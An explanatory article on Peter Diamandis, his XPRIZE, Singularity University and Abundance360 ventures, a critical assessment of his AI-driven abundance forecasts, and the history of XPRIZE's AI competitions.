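# Peter Diamandis, the XPRIZE Foundation and the case for AI-driven abundance

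## Peter Diamandis and the organisations he built

Peter Diamandis (born 1961) is an American entrepreneur and author who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions for new technology, and serves as its executive chairman. He co-founded Singularity University, which sells courses on emerging technology to executives, and he leads Abundance360, a paid membership programme for founders and investors. In his books and talks, he argues that AI and other fast-improving technologies can give every person on Earth enough food, water, energy, health care and education. He calls this abundance. In *The Impresario Who Sells Prizes*, an interview in MIT Technology Review, he said he meant basic needs for seven billion people, "not a life of luxury".

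In 2015 Diamandis called AI an opportunity and not a threat. By November 2026 he wanted developers to pace their most advanced work and to put alignment ahead of everything else. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value.

The World Economic Forum's short profile, *Peter H. Diamandis*, lists a degree in molecular genetics and a master's in aerospace engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a medical degree from Harvard, and a mission "to open the space frontier for humanity". His early ventures were in space. He co-founded the International Space University as a medical student, and in 1989 he became chief executive of a start-up that designed small launch rockets. It was sold in 1993 for $250,000, and the buyer eventually cancelled the rocket. Diamandis then read the memoir of Charles Lindbergh, who had flown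 the Atlantic in 1927 to win a cash prize, and in 1994 he founded XPRIZE to offer a similar prize for spaceflight.

### How an incentive prize works

An incentive prize is money promised to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. A sponsor provides the money and the foundation sets the goal. Teams choose their own methods and cover their own costs. The foundation pays only for results, so the teams carry most of the risk of failure.

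The wording of the task matters, and Diamandis (2009), in *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs*, asked for a specific, measurable goal. Invest in Results' *Prototypes*, a text by XPRIZE staff, recommends incentive prizes for problems where nobody yet knows the best approach, and contrasts them with the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes, which honour finished work. Diamandis told MIT Technology Review that the chance to "feast" by winning leads competitors to take risks that would otherwise look too high, and that in a large enough field, whoever succeeds will have done something new.

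The foundation still tells the story of its first contest more often than any other. Diamandis announced the contest in St. Louis in May 1996, before it had any teams or prize money. The family of Anousheh Ansari, a technology entrepreneur, later covered the $10 million prize through an insurance policy, and the contest took their name. To win, a private team had to fly a piloted craft to space twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne did so on October 4, 2004. NASA (2004) put the altitude at 100 kilometres. Burt Rutan designed the craft, and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for it. According to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, 26 teams had by then invested more than $100 million in research and development, ten times the prize.

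Sponsors like that ratio, but it is less attractive to teams. An even split of the $100 million comes to about $3.8 million per team, while a one-in-26 chance at $10 million is worth less than $400,000. The purse alone could not have justified entering, so teams needed some other reward, such as publicity or a technology they could sell afterwards. The winners got one when Richard Branson licensed their technology to create Virgin Galactic. When MIT Technology Review asked Diamandis whether the contests were only for the wealthy, he said all the teams use "the theater of the prize". That may be so, but the team that won this prize had a billionaire backer.

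XPRIZE has since moved beyond space into health, climate, education and AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the March Fortune article *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, put the total at 30 prizes and more than $600 million in purses. The foundation's website lists the same number of contests but $519 million in prize capital, along with 35,000 innovators in 173 countries. It also credits that capital with $31 billion in economic and social value, though this is the foundation's estimate of its own effect and should be treated with caution.

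### Singularity University

Diamandis pitched his second large institution to Ray Kurzweil over dinner in 2008. Kurzweil is an inventor and author who forecasts that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence within decades. Diamandis recalled to Parton in 2023, in *Unraveling the Future*, that he proposed the institution because there was nowhere a person could get an immersive understanding of exponential technologies and what happens when they combine.

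An exponential technology is one whose performance doubles, or whose cost halves, at a roughly regular interval. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by 2<sup>30</sup>, a little over a billion, whereas thirty equal steps take a walker only thirty paces. Diamandis's usual illustration is the early digital camera, whose resolution doubled several times while still seeming negligible. A technology that doubles every year takes thirty years to improve a billionfold, while one that doubles every three years takes ninety.

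Kurzweil became chancellor and announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that about 40 students would form the first class and live in dormitories on NASA's Ames campus in Silicon Valley, and that the founders hoped for 120 the following summer. The main programme lasted ten weeks and was for people who wanted to apply technology to problems such as poverty and disease. Sponsors included Google, Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech. Despite its name, Singularity has never been an accredited university.

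Singularity University began as a non-profit. In 2013 it became Singularity Education Group, a benefit corporation, meaning a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. In February 2018, the same month it welcomed a new group of investors, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation reported allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student, that an executive had aided a theft, and that the organisation had discriminated against staff. It also reported that Google had ended a grant of $1.5 million a year.

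Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, replied as chief executive that many of the accusations concerned the predecessor organisation and that outside audits had found its employment practices compliant. He said Google had reduced its funding for the summer programme only after Singularity chose to postpone and rebuild it, and that 14 staff left because of Singularity's choice, not Google's. He disputed the order of events and the motive, but not that the flagship programme had stopped, that Google was giving it less, or that people had lost their jobs. Nail himself left in November 2019. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*, which quotes Bloomberg, reported further staff cuts and "an extended decline".

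The organisation survived in a narrower form. Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* describes the present business as executive education and counts more than 15,000 alumni. The main product is a five-day course in Mountain View, California. Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort* lists a fee of $15,900, excluding hotel and travel, and an average group size of 100. Of the participants, 21 percent come from finance, 18 percent from consumer businesses, 16 percent from manufacturing, and 13 percent each from government and technology. A sample timetable from an earlier cohort starts with an introduction to exponentials and moves on to AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, with sessions on ethics and AI policy. Singularity University also sells online courses from $449.

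Readers of AI debates sometimes confuse Singularity University with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a separate non-profit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both groups expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence, but Diamandis's school taught executives to profit from it, while the institute's leaders had concluded by 2024 that human extinction was the default outcome of further AI development. The institute's subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

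### Abundance360, Moonshots and Metatrends

Diamandis came to think that a single course was not enough. In 2013 he started Abundance360, now Singularity's top programme. He told Parton that he had committed to running it for 25 years, "sort of like a countdown to the singularity", by which he meant the point after which nobody can predict what will happen.

Membership is by application. Abundance360's *Abundance Application* sets out the terms for 2026–27:

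| Tier | Price per year | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | $12,500 | Workshops, monthly member forums, quarterly question sessions with Diamandis, the annual summit by video |
| Fellow | $27,500 | The same, plus the summit in person and its "Longevity Lounge" |
| Patron | $55,000 | The same, plus an extra summit day, private lunches, front-row seats and direct access to Diamandis |

Patron membership costs twice as much as Fellow membership, and nearly everything it adds is closer access to Diamandis and the speakers. Abundance360 reports more than 600 members. If all of them paid at least the lowest list price, fees would total at least $7.5 million a year. Abundance360 markets the programme to people who want to "accelerate their wealth" and their global impact together.

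AI took up much of the 2026 summit. Singularity University's *2026 Abundance Summit* recordings include a conversation with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and a session on scientific discovery with Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work for scientists. Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit spoke on "the coming agentic workforce", meaning AI systems that carry out jobs on their own. Paige Bailey of Google DeepMind helped review the past year in AI, and a workshop taught members to set up a first "AI employee". Four robot makers also had sessions. None of the 24 recordings has safety, alignment or risk in its title, though speakers may well have raised those subjects. Most of the people on the AI and robotics programme build or sell the technology, and the organisers gave no session to anyone whose job is to address its risks.

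Outside the membership, Diamandis reaches the public mainly through the Moonshots podcast and Metatrends, his newsletter about the same technologies. On the podcast, he and three regular co-hosts discuss the week's events in AI, energy, longevity and space. The co-hosts are Salim Ismail, who runs a business-advice firm, OpenExO; Dave Blundin, a venture investor; and Alex Wissner-Gross, who heads a company called Reified. They recorded one episode live at the 2026 summit.

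### How the parts feed one another

The Future Vision XPRIZE, a contest for short films with a hopeful view of technology, involved nearly every part of this network within a year. Its organisers announced it to paying members at the 2026 summit. Anousheh Ansari, now XPRIZE's chief executive, whose family had funded the first prize, was on stage. Google backed the contest, and Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, became a sponsor. The final was part of a public event named after the podcast, which Diamandis was to host in Los Angeles on September 25, 2026.

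Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters*, which the organisers addressed to readers of a visual-effects magazine, advertised 1,500 seats and $5.5 million in awards. The money covered two contests, including a second XPRIZE for businesses built with Google's Gemini models, which was to finish at the same event. Wood and a Google product lead were judges for the second contest, while Diamandis judged neither. The event's backers included Marc Benioff of Salesforce and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz.

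The books draw people to the events, some of the wealthy attendees pay for prizes, and the prizes produce demonstrations that Diamandis can use in his next book or speech. This arrangement has raised money for research that might not otherwise have found it, but it also gives everyone involved a reason to overstate the successes. Claims about the Ansari contest's effects have grown over time. XPRIZE credits it in one account with a private space industry worth over $2 billion, and in another with launching a commercial space industry worth $596 billion. According to the Moonshots invitation, commercial spaceflight "exists because of it". SpaceX, which now dominates rocket launches, was founded in 2002 and did not compete.

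Diamandis also has money in the fields he promotes. He co-founded BOLD Capital Partners, a venture fund of about $600 million that invests in biotechnology and longevity, and he is executive chairman of Fountain Life, which sells diagnostics and treatments meant to lengthen healthy life. *Abundance Summit*, Abundance360's announcement of its 2025 event, lists Fountain Life as a sponsor, along with Google. In 2023 XPRIZE launched a $101 million contest for therapies that restore at least ten years of muscle, immune and cognitive function in older people. A convincing winner would presumably raise the value of many companies in that field, including his own. The title of Friend's (2025) New Yorker profile, *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, links the pursuit of longer life to investors' hope of huge returns.

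Diamandis is open about all of this and sees no conflict in it. He told Parton that the world's biggest problems are its biggest business opportunities, and that an entrepreneur is someone who finds a great problem and solves it. On that view, having a stake in the solution is a sign of seriousness. The position is coherent, but his audience has to work out whether he is reporting on a technology or selling it.

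In January 2021, Diamandis brought executives to an indoor, mostly unmasked Abundance360 summit near Los Angeles while the area banned gatherings and its intensive-care units were full (Guo, 2021, *He started a covid-19 vaccine company. Then he hosted a superspreader event*). Some had paid more than $30,000. More than two dozen attendees caught the virus. Diamandis apologised and held a webinar meant to give them health information. According to The Daily Beast's *Biotech Executive Apologizes for Superspreader Conference by Promoting His Unapproved Products*, he used it to promote unproven treatments and one of his own companies.

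## The abundance argument and how well it has held up

Diamandis has made the case for abundance in four books, which he wrote with the science journalist Steven Kotler. Each book adds a step:

- *Abundance* (2012): most scarcity is a problem of access, and technology can open up access.
- *Bold* (2015): once a technology becomes digital it improves exponentially, and whatever depends on it becomes cheap and then common.
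- *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020): exponential technologies speed one another up when engineers combine them.
- *We Are as Gods* (April 2026): people can adapt fast enough to live well through the change.

If all of this holds, everyone on Earth can soon have goods and services that only the wealthy once had.

### Scarcity as a problem of access

*Abundance* opens with the history of aluminium. The metal makes up 8.3 percent of the Earth's crust by weight, but it never occurs in pure form, and it was once so expensive that Napoleon III gave aluminium utensils to his guests of honour and gold ones to everyone else. In 1886 two chemists independently found a way to extract it with electricity, and it became cheap. Diamandis concludes, in Barnes & Noble's excerpt from the book, that "few resources are truly scarce; they're mainly inaccessible."

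He applies the same reasoning to energy. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the atmosphere, and roughly half of that reaches the ground, which is more than five thousand times the 16 or so terawatts humanity was using in 2008. This comparison rules out a shortage of sunlight, but it doesn't include the cost of collecting, storing and moving the energy, which determines whether a poor household gets any.

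Diamandis and Kotler rank human needs in a pyramid with food, water and shelter at its base, according to *Abundance*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of their book. Besides technology, they count on hobbyist inventors, rich founders who give their money away, and the "rising billion", meaning the world's poorest people as they come online and start to trade. In the book, they promise abundance "within a generation". In an interview excerpted in AIChE's *Extra Optimism for Earth Day 2012* (2012), Diamandis gave a timeline of "two to three decades", which puts the deadline for his main forecast between 2032 and 2042.

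Kotler and Diamandis report in *Technology Solved Scarcity*, a summary of their latest book, that over the past twenty years more than a billion people gained electricity and more than two billion gained safe drinking water. In *The Exponential World Ahead*, his slides for an April 2026 talk, Diamandis reports that the share of children who died before the age of five fell from 42 percent in 1800 to under 5 percent in 2023. Much of that fall came before cheap computers, through clean water, vaccines and better food. It is strong evidence that life can improve for nearly everyone, but weaker evidence that digital technology is the reason.

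Kotler and Diamandis also explain why few people notice the gains. Evolution favoured ancestors who reacted quickly to danger, so people pay more attention to bad news, and media companies profit from it. They cite a 2023 study of more than 100,000 Upworthy posts, in which each negative word in a headline raised the click rate by two to three percent. In the same summary they say social media users are twice as likely to click on negative news, and Diamandis (2026), in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, puts the extra attention at tenfold. The bias is real, though its size evidently depends on what one measures, and its existence doesn't mean that any particular piece of bad news is wrong.

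### The Six Ds

In *Bold*, Diamandis and Kotler describe six stages, the Six Ds, that take a product from expensive to nearly free. Photography went through all of them. Engineers *digitized* it by turning pictures into numbers. Progress was then *deceptive*, because the pictures were still useless after the first doublings in resolution. Further doublings made digital cameras good enough to be *disruptive*, and film companies lost their market. Each extra picture now cost nothing, so photography was *demonetized*. It was *dematerialized* when the camera disappeared into the phone, and *democratized* when billions of people had camera phones.

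*The "Six Ds of Exponential Development"* on bobmorris.biz quotes the book's examples of demonetization: Skype for long-distance calls, Craigslist for classified advertising and Napster for music. All three deal in information, which costs almost nothing to copy, whereas every loaf of bread takes as much flour as the first. The Six Ds therefore describe well what happened to phones and music, but they are a doubtful guide to food, water and housing, which are at the base of the abundance pyramid.

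### Accelerating returns and convergence

The claim that digital technologies keep accelerating comes from Ray Kurzweil, who founded Singularity University with Diamandis. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Kurzweil generalised this into a law of accelerating returns. Engineers use today's computers to design faster ones, so each improvement speeds up the next. Any technology that engineers can express in code gains from the same loop.

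In *Convergence*, the opening chapter of the 2020 book, Diamandis and Kotler repeat Kurzweil's calculation that the next hundred years will bring twenty thousand years of technological change. The figure assumes that the pace of change doubles every ten years. If each decade counts at its closing pace, a century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of change at the starting pace. In his 2026 slides, Diamandis quotes Kurzweil as saying that the decade to 2035 will bring as much change as the century before it. This follows from the same assumption, because each term in a doubling series is about as large as all the earlier terms combined. Neither claim is independent evidence for the other, and there is no agreed unit of technological change for checking them.

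Kurzweil's dates are easier to test. He expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029. He also expects a singularity, when he thinks people will merge with AI and become vastly more intelligent, at around 2045, according to expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an outline of his latest book. Diamandis's timetable relies on both dates. If AI can do the work of scientists by 2029, research becomes much cheaper just before the date of his own forecast. The 2029 date has held up well, and in November 2026 Diamandis reported that even the historian Yuval Noah Harari now finds it "so conservative". The 2045 date is harder to judge from fast progress in language models, because Kurzweil expects tiny machines to connect the brain to remote computers, and that progress is little evidence of whether anyone can build them.

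Convergence is Diamandis and Kotler's own addition, and they explain it through the air taxi. A helicopter is loud and dangerous because it hangs from one large rotor. Several small electric rotors are quieter, and the aircraft can still land if one or two fail. Engineers needed simulation software, light materials and 3-D printing to make the motors. No pilot can adjust a dozen motors at once, so the aircraft also needs fast computers and the cheap sensors that the smartphone industry had developed. Finally, it needs batteries that electric cars had already improved. (The chapter asks for batteries that hold 350 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. It should be watt-hours, a thousand times less.)

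*We Are as Gods* (Diamandis and Kotler, 2026) gives a better example in PRIMA, a retinal implant for people who have lost their sight to macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses sends infrared light to a two-millimetre chip behind the retina, and the chip stimulates the nerve cells that still work. In a European trial with 32 patients, average eyesight improved from 20/450 to 20/160, which is still poor but better than the American threshold for legal blindness. The implant draws on advances in computing, AI, chip-making and materials, and it would hardly work without any one of them. This dependence can also delay a product, since it has to wait for the slowest of the technologies it needs.

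### How fast the curves move

In his slides, Diamandis presents the thirty doublings as a walk that starts at one metre and reaches 1,073,741,824 metres, or 26 trips around the Earth. After fifteen doublings the walker has gone about 33 kilometres, or 0.003 percent of the way, and the last doubling covers half the distance.

The outcome depends heavily on the doubling time, and Diamandis is careless about it. *We Are as Gods* puts the doubling time in Moore's law at eighteen months on one page and at a year on the next, while the slides put it at two years. Over thirty years, doubling every year gives a billionfold improvement, doubling every eighteen months gives a millionfold one, and doubling every two years gives one of about 33,000-fold.

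Diamandis's favourite recent example is the battery. In *Proof of Abundance… And How to Survive It*, an April 2026 newsletter, he wrote that a lithium battery cost $10,000 in 1991 and costs less than $100 today. He gives no unit, but the figures only make sense per kilowatt-hour of storage, since a phone battery never cost $10,000 and an electric car's battery pack still costs thousands. A hundredfold fall over 35 years is an average fall of about 12 percent a year (0.01<sup>1/35</sup> ≈ 0.877), which halves the price every five years or slightly more. The endpoints are round numbers, but even with a starting price of $5,000 the yearly fall would be almost 11 percent.

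The same newsletter reports that two-carat laboratory-grown diamonds have become 80 percent cheaper since January 2020. Diamandis (2026), in *The Age of Programmable Biology*, adds that sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs about $200 now. He made that point while announcing an investment firm in the field. The same calculation gives very different speeds:

| Product | Fall in price | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
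|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium batteries, 1991–2026 | 100-fold | 12% | 5.3 years |
| Laboratory-grown diamonds, 2020–2026 | 5-fold | 23% | 2.7 years |
| Computing, at an 18-month doubling | – | 37% | 1.5 years |
| Genome sequencing, 2001–2026 | 500,000-fold | 41% | 1.3 years |

All four count as exponential technologies, but thirty halvings at the battery's pace would take 158 years. That is slower than an audience would expect after hearing the story of the thirty doublings, though a steady decline of 12 percent a year is still remarkable and has made electric cars practical.

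### What happened to the forecasts

Several of the books' forecasts were for dates that have now passed. In 2012 Diamandis wrote that by the end of 2013 "the vast majority of humanity" would share in the Web's instant, cheap communication and information. By his and Kotler's later count, 2.4 billion people were online in 2012, about a third of the world, and 5.5 billion were by 2025, about two-thirds. Access grew as he predicted, but his date was off by more than a decade unless one counts anybody with a basic mobile phone. They also say that more than seven billion people had smartphones by 2025, but that is at least 1.5 billion more than were online, so the figure probably counts phones or subscriptions rather than people.

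The 2020 book made bolder predictions. Its first chapter describes Uber's plan to have air taxis operating in Dallas and Los Angeles by 2023, at an eventual 44 cents per passenger mile, less than the running cost of a car. On that basis, Diamandis and Kotler predicted that by around 2027 people would order a flight as easily as an Uber, and that by 2030 flying could be a major way to get around. Uber sold its air-taxi division to the aircraft maker Joby in December 2020, and neither city had a service by the end of 2023. The later predictions could still come true, but there is little time left for ordering a flight to become as easy as ordering a car by 2027.

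They also reported a plan by Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, to provide a million trips a day in 2020, adding that it "might be ambitious". In spring 2025 Waymo was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week, or about 36,000 a day. It has kept growing, and self-driving taxis are now common in several American cities, so the forecast looks more premature than wrong.

The hyperloop, a train that would run in a near-vacuum tube, did worse. Hyperloop One expected certification in 2023 and passenger tests by 2025, but it closed at the end of 2023 without building a commercial line. The chapter discloses that Diamandis had been a founding member of the company's board.

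Even in computing, one prediction did not come true on time. The average $1,000 laptop was supposed to match the human brain in 2023, at 10<sup>16</sup> cycles per second. The Book Review India (2023) quoted this prediction, but a good laptop at that price could do perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second that year, a thousandth as many.

In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler recall that in 2012 they predicted self-driving cars, flying cars and delivery drones, and they conclude that "our prediction is reality". As evidence they cite more than thirty self-driving car companies, flying-car companies working in Asia and the Middle East, and thousands of drone deliveries a day by Zipline. Zipline's deliveries of medicine are a success. But Diamandis and Kotler had defined abundance in transport as travel that is safer, cleaner and cheaper than ever before, and the number of companies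 doesn't show whether travel has become any of these.

These forecasts are unrepresentative because most concern transport, where certification and construction cause delays. Even so, Diamandis took several of the dates from executives with a commercial interest, and he treated a working prototype as if most of the job were done.

### The economic objections

Critics of exponential forecasts point out that growth curves flatten. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and nobody can tell from it when growth will slow. Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Diamandis and Kotler make a similar case for graphics chips, and say that growth in computing power sped up from a doubling to a tenfold rise every year between 2012 and 2022. Some of that growth came from higher spending. Diamandis's own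 slides put AI investment at $400 million a day in 2024 and more than $2 billion a day in 2026. Abundance requires computing to become cheaper, but buying twice as many chips doubles computing power without lowering its price.

Lance Ulanoff raises a related worry about physical limits in TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*. He objects that AI does not change the fundamentals of resources and energy, and itself uses a great deal of power and water. Ulanoff is criticizing Musk, but Diamandis makes much the same promise. Diamandis would answer with solar power, and he points out that renewables now make up 49.4 percent of the world's electricity capacity. But capacity is the most a plant can produce, and solar panels produce nothing at night, so renewables supply a smaller share of the electricity people actually use.

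The abundance argument has more trouble with housing, care and schooling, which do not get cheaper as computing does. The economist William Baumol explained part of this in the 1960s. A nurse can't wash many more patients in an hour than a nurse could fifty years ago, but hospitals have to raise nurses' pay as wages rise elsewhere, or the nurses will leave. Care therefore becomes more expensive because other industries become more productive. Kotler and Diamandis calculate that a modern smartphone does what $7.1 million worth of equipment would have done in the 1980s. They conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires, but people can't use this kind of wealth to pay rent.

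Diamandis argues that AI and robots will do the expensive work. In *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem* (2026), he imagines a free tutor for every child, a cancer diagnosis in minutes instead of weeks, and a $400,000 house that a 3-D printer builds for $80,000. The tutor is the most believable, because teaching is partly conveying information and a language model can already explain algebra at almost no cost. The house is the least believable, because a printer can make the walls cheaper, but nobody will sell the house for $80,000 if the land costs $150,000.

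Falling prices also don't determine who benefits. Kirkus Reviews' *We Are as Gods* found the question of who will control the technologies "conspicuously absent" from the latest book. Diamandis raised a version of that question in the April newsletter, where he wrote that technology creates abundance and "institutions decide who captures it", then asked whether people have the wisdom to build the right institutions. He told Altucher (2026), in *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic*, to expect job cuts and unemployment, along with a "universal high income" and much cheaper services. But governments would have to create such an income and tax somebody to pay for it, and falling costs won't force them to do so.

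### AI progress and the concessions of 2026

The evidence so far supports Diamandis on the speed of AI progress. The evaluation group METR, in its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. His April slides give the same pace for growth in computing power. The effect on the wider economy has been small by comparison. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, from the same month, estimated that building data centres has added about 0.3 percent to American output, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Diamandis's April slides featured Musk's prediction of growth above 10 percent within 12 to 18 months.

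The gap doesn't refute Diamandis, because businesses need time to reorganise around a new technology, and an exponential curve in what he calls its "deceptive" stage would look much like this. But any lack of results could be explained by calling the stage deceptive, so the argument needs to specify a point by which results must appear.

In April, Diamandis wrote that abundance was already "in the data, right now", but by August he was asking the industry to demonstrate it. He had asked his followers on X how technology companies could regain the public's trust, and he endorsed the reply that they should "prove out the abundance thesis" in health, housing, education and the cost of living. He cited a finding that 71 percent of Americans oppose a data centre in their community, and attributed the opposition to wages and bills. He also repeated a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,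 that AI companies have not delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

He has shifted on jobs as well. In April he said that AI had created 640,000 American jobs between 2023 and 2025, and that it would create more opportunity than it destroyed, as the steam engine and the internet had. That figure counts new jobs without subtracting lost ones. In October, *AI Is Creating Two Different Futures for Young People* (Diamandis, 2026) described a 22-year-old biology graduate who had applied for 511 jobs and been turned down by a supermarket after an interview with a chatbot. Diamandis noted that AI isn't to blame for every weakness in the job market, but wrote that "we are automating the bottom rungs of the career ladder" before anyone has worked out how young people will climb it.

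Diamandis's hopeful counterexample was a 27-year-old engineer at Cisco. The company's president gave him unlimited use of AI and a team of two to rewrite 98 percent of its old code within 24 months. Diamandis thinks more young people should take their future into their own hands. He told Yusof (2026), in *Peter Diamandis on AI, abundance, and the future of humanity*, that schools should turn out "purpose-driven creators instead of consumers". But the engineer had already co-founded a company, and he joined Cisco when it bought that company. His story shows what AI can do for someone who starts with talent and backing, which is narrower than the promise of abundance for everyone.

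## How optimism shaped XPRIZE's AI competitions

Diamandis was trying to "prove out the abundance thesis" with prizes long before his followers on X asked the industry to do so. XPRIZE has announced four AI contests since 2014. Diamandis presented two of them, the Watson and Future Vision prizes, as an answer to pessimism about technology.

| Contest | Main sponsor | Purse | Task | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
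| A.I. XPRIZE, 2014 | TED | Not specified at launch | Build an AI whose talk wins a standing ovation | None |
| IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, 2016–2021 | IBM | $5 million | Use AI on any large human problem | Zzapp Malaria |
| Build with Gemini, 2026 | Google | $2 million | Launch an AI business and earn revenue within 90 days | Polyfork |
| Future Vision, 2026 | Google | $3.5 million | Make a three-minute trailer or short film about a hopeful future | *The Gifted* |

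### A standing ovation for a machine

In March 2014 Diamandis and Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences, offered a prize for an AI that could give a compelling TED talk with no human involvement. Diamandis hoped the contest would speed up AI for research, education and health care, according to Nanowerk's *XPRIZE and TED announce a global competition to advance artificial intelligence* (2014). The organisers asked the public to help write the rules, such as whether the AI should walk on stage as a robot or be only a voice.

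Popular Science's *Solve for Standing Ovation* described sample rules. Teams would receive 100 topics in advance. At the conference, the organisers or the audience would pick one, and the machine would have 30 minutes to prepare a three-minute talk. The audience would vote by applauding. Anderson would then ask the machine two questions, and a panel of experts would add their votes.

Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, liked the idea but called this version "easily cheatable". A team could hire writers to script all 100 talks and play back the right one without using any AI. It could also program in the jokes and mannerisms that TED audiences reward. Goodman suggested giving the machine a random topic on the spot, which he could imagine one handling within five years or so. Any leading language model can now do it. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a professor of artificial intelligence at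 the University of Hertfordshire, made the more basic objection that the hard problems in robotics were about dealing with the world, not performing.

The Ansari prize had required teams to reach a set altitude, which instruments can measure, but applause depends on how an audience feels, and a good script can produce it. The contest does not seem to have got beyond its announcement, and two years later Diamandis returned to TED with a different AI prize.

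### The Watson prize and the "dystopian conversation"

Diamandis told the TED audience in February 2016 that he was "sick and tired of the dystopian conversation around artificial intelligence" (AFP, *X Prize aims to show AI is friend not foe*, 2016). He and IBM were offering $5 million to teams that could show how people and AI might solve large problems together. Stephanie Wander, who led the prize's design, told Engadget that its purpose was to "directly address the dystopian narrative" (*XPRIZE is challenging A.I. to save the world*, 2016).

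The Christian Science Monitor's *$5 million prize for A.I. targets the 'dystopian conversation'* discussed the launch alongside an open letter on autonomous weapons that Stephen Hawking and thousands of others had signed the previous July. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the newspaper that she wanted to "ring-fence the dangerous technology", not to destroy a whole field. A useful medical app could not have addressed her concern, because she had never denied that AI could be useful.

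For the first time, XPRIZE let teams choose their own problem. This format attracted more than 150 teams, but it lacked the specific, measurable goal that Diamandis had recommended in 2009. Judges had to compare malaria control with the treatment of depression, which have no common unit of measurement. XPRIZE had them assess technical impact, real-world impact, how far that impact could grow, and "ethics and safety".

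The original plan for the final would have repeated the weakness of 2014. Teams would compete for $500,000 at IBM's Watson conferences, then three finalists would give "jaw-dropping, awe-inspiring" talks at TED in 2020, and the audience would award one of them $4.5 million. Ten semifinalists presented their work at TED's New York headquarters in February 2020, but judges chose the finalists. The pandemic then forced the organisers to hold the final online, and an international jury picked the winner in June 2021. Zzapp Malaria received $3 million, Aifred Health $1 million and Marinus Analytics $500,000, splitting the $4.5 million once meant for a single team.

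Zzapp, an Israeli company, fights malaria by treating the standing water where mosquitoes breed. Its software uses satellite and drone images, topography and weather data to predict where that water will collect, and a phone app guides field workers to it. Fierce Healthcare reported that the app works on simple phones and without a constant internet connection. Aifred's software helps doctors choose treatments for depression, and Marinus helps police find victims of sex trafficking. Marinus said its tool identified an estimated 3,800 victims in 2019.

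When it won, Zzapp planned to eliminate malaria from the island country of São Tomé and Príncipe within two years. It missed that target, but in 2023 Zzapp staff and local health officials published the results of a pilot in three of the country's seven districts and reported that malaria cases had fallen by about half. That is a large effect for a cheap method, though the company helped to evaluate its own product.

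IBM had good reasons to pay for the contest, which carried the name of its main AI brand and was meant to bring teams to its conferences. IBM data scientists wrote a weather-analysis algorithm for Zzapp, and IBM's health division supplied Aifred with millions of records on depression. As the two leading winners, Zzapp and Aifred were also good publicity for IBM's technology, though none of this suggests that the jury favoured either company.

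### Revenue as the test

Build with Gemini, which XPRIZE (2026) announced at Google's developer conference in May, had a much stricter test. Teams had 90 days to launch a real business, find users and earn revenue. Entries had to fit one of five categories: education, job creation, services for small businesses, access to finance, and professional services. Diamandis said that solving a problem with software had always required a team of engineers, but "that filter is gone".

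Judges gave equal weight to business viability, "AI-native operations" (roughly, how much of the business AI runs) and impact in the chosen category. The winner was to receive $500,000, and 24 smaller prizes made up the rest of the $2 million. On September 25, XPRIZE (2026) named Lucas Martinic's Polyfork the winner.

Revenue is harder to fake than applause because it shows that somebody wanted the product enough to pay for it. But it doesn't show that the product did any good, and judging by revenue favours products whose customers have money. A free tutor for poor children, one of Diamandis's examples of abundance, would have had trouble winning. The three criteria also left out ethics and safety, which had been one of the four criteria in the Watson contest.

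Google supplied the models, coding tools and hosting, so every business that survives the contest may become a paying customer. This is a closer commercial tie than IBM had.

### A prize for hopeful science fiction

Diamandis returned to the subject of his 2016 speech with Future Vision. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he could hardly think of a positive film about technology, and said of the futures shown in most films, "why would you want to live there?" His model was *Star Trek*, and he recruited its creator's son to support the prize.

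Five finalists were to get $100,000 each from the purse, and another $500,000 was set aside for other awards. The remaining $2.5 million was for turning the winning idea into a feature film. *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) describes it as an equity investment, which normally gives the investor a share in the film, so the purse was less generous than it sounds. More than 2,500 people or teams entered. The public could choose the winner of a separate audience award by comparing the top 50 trailers in pairs, according to *Future Vision XPRIZE* (Kelley, 2026).

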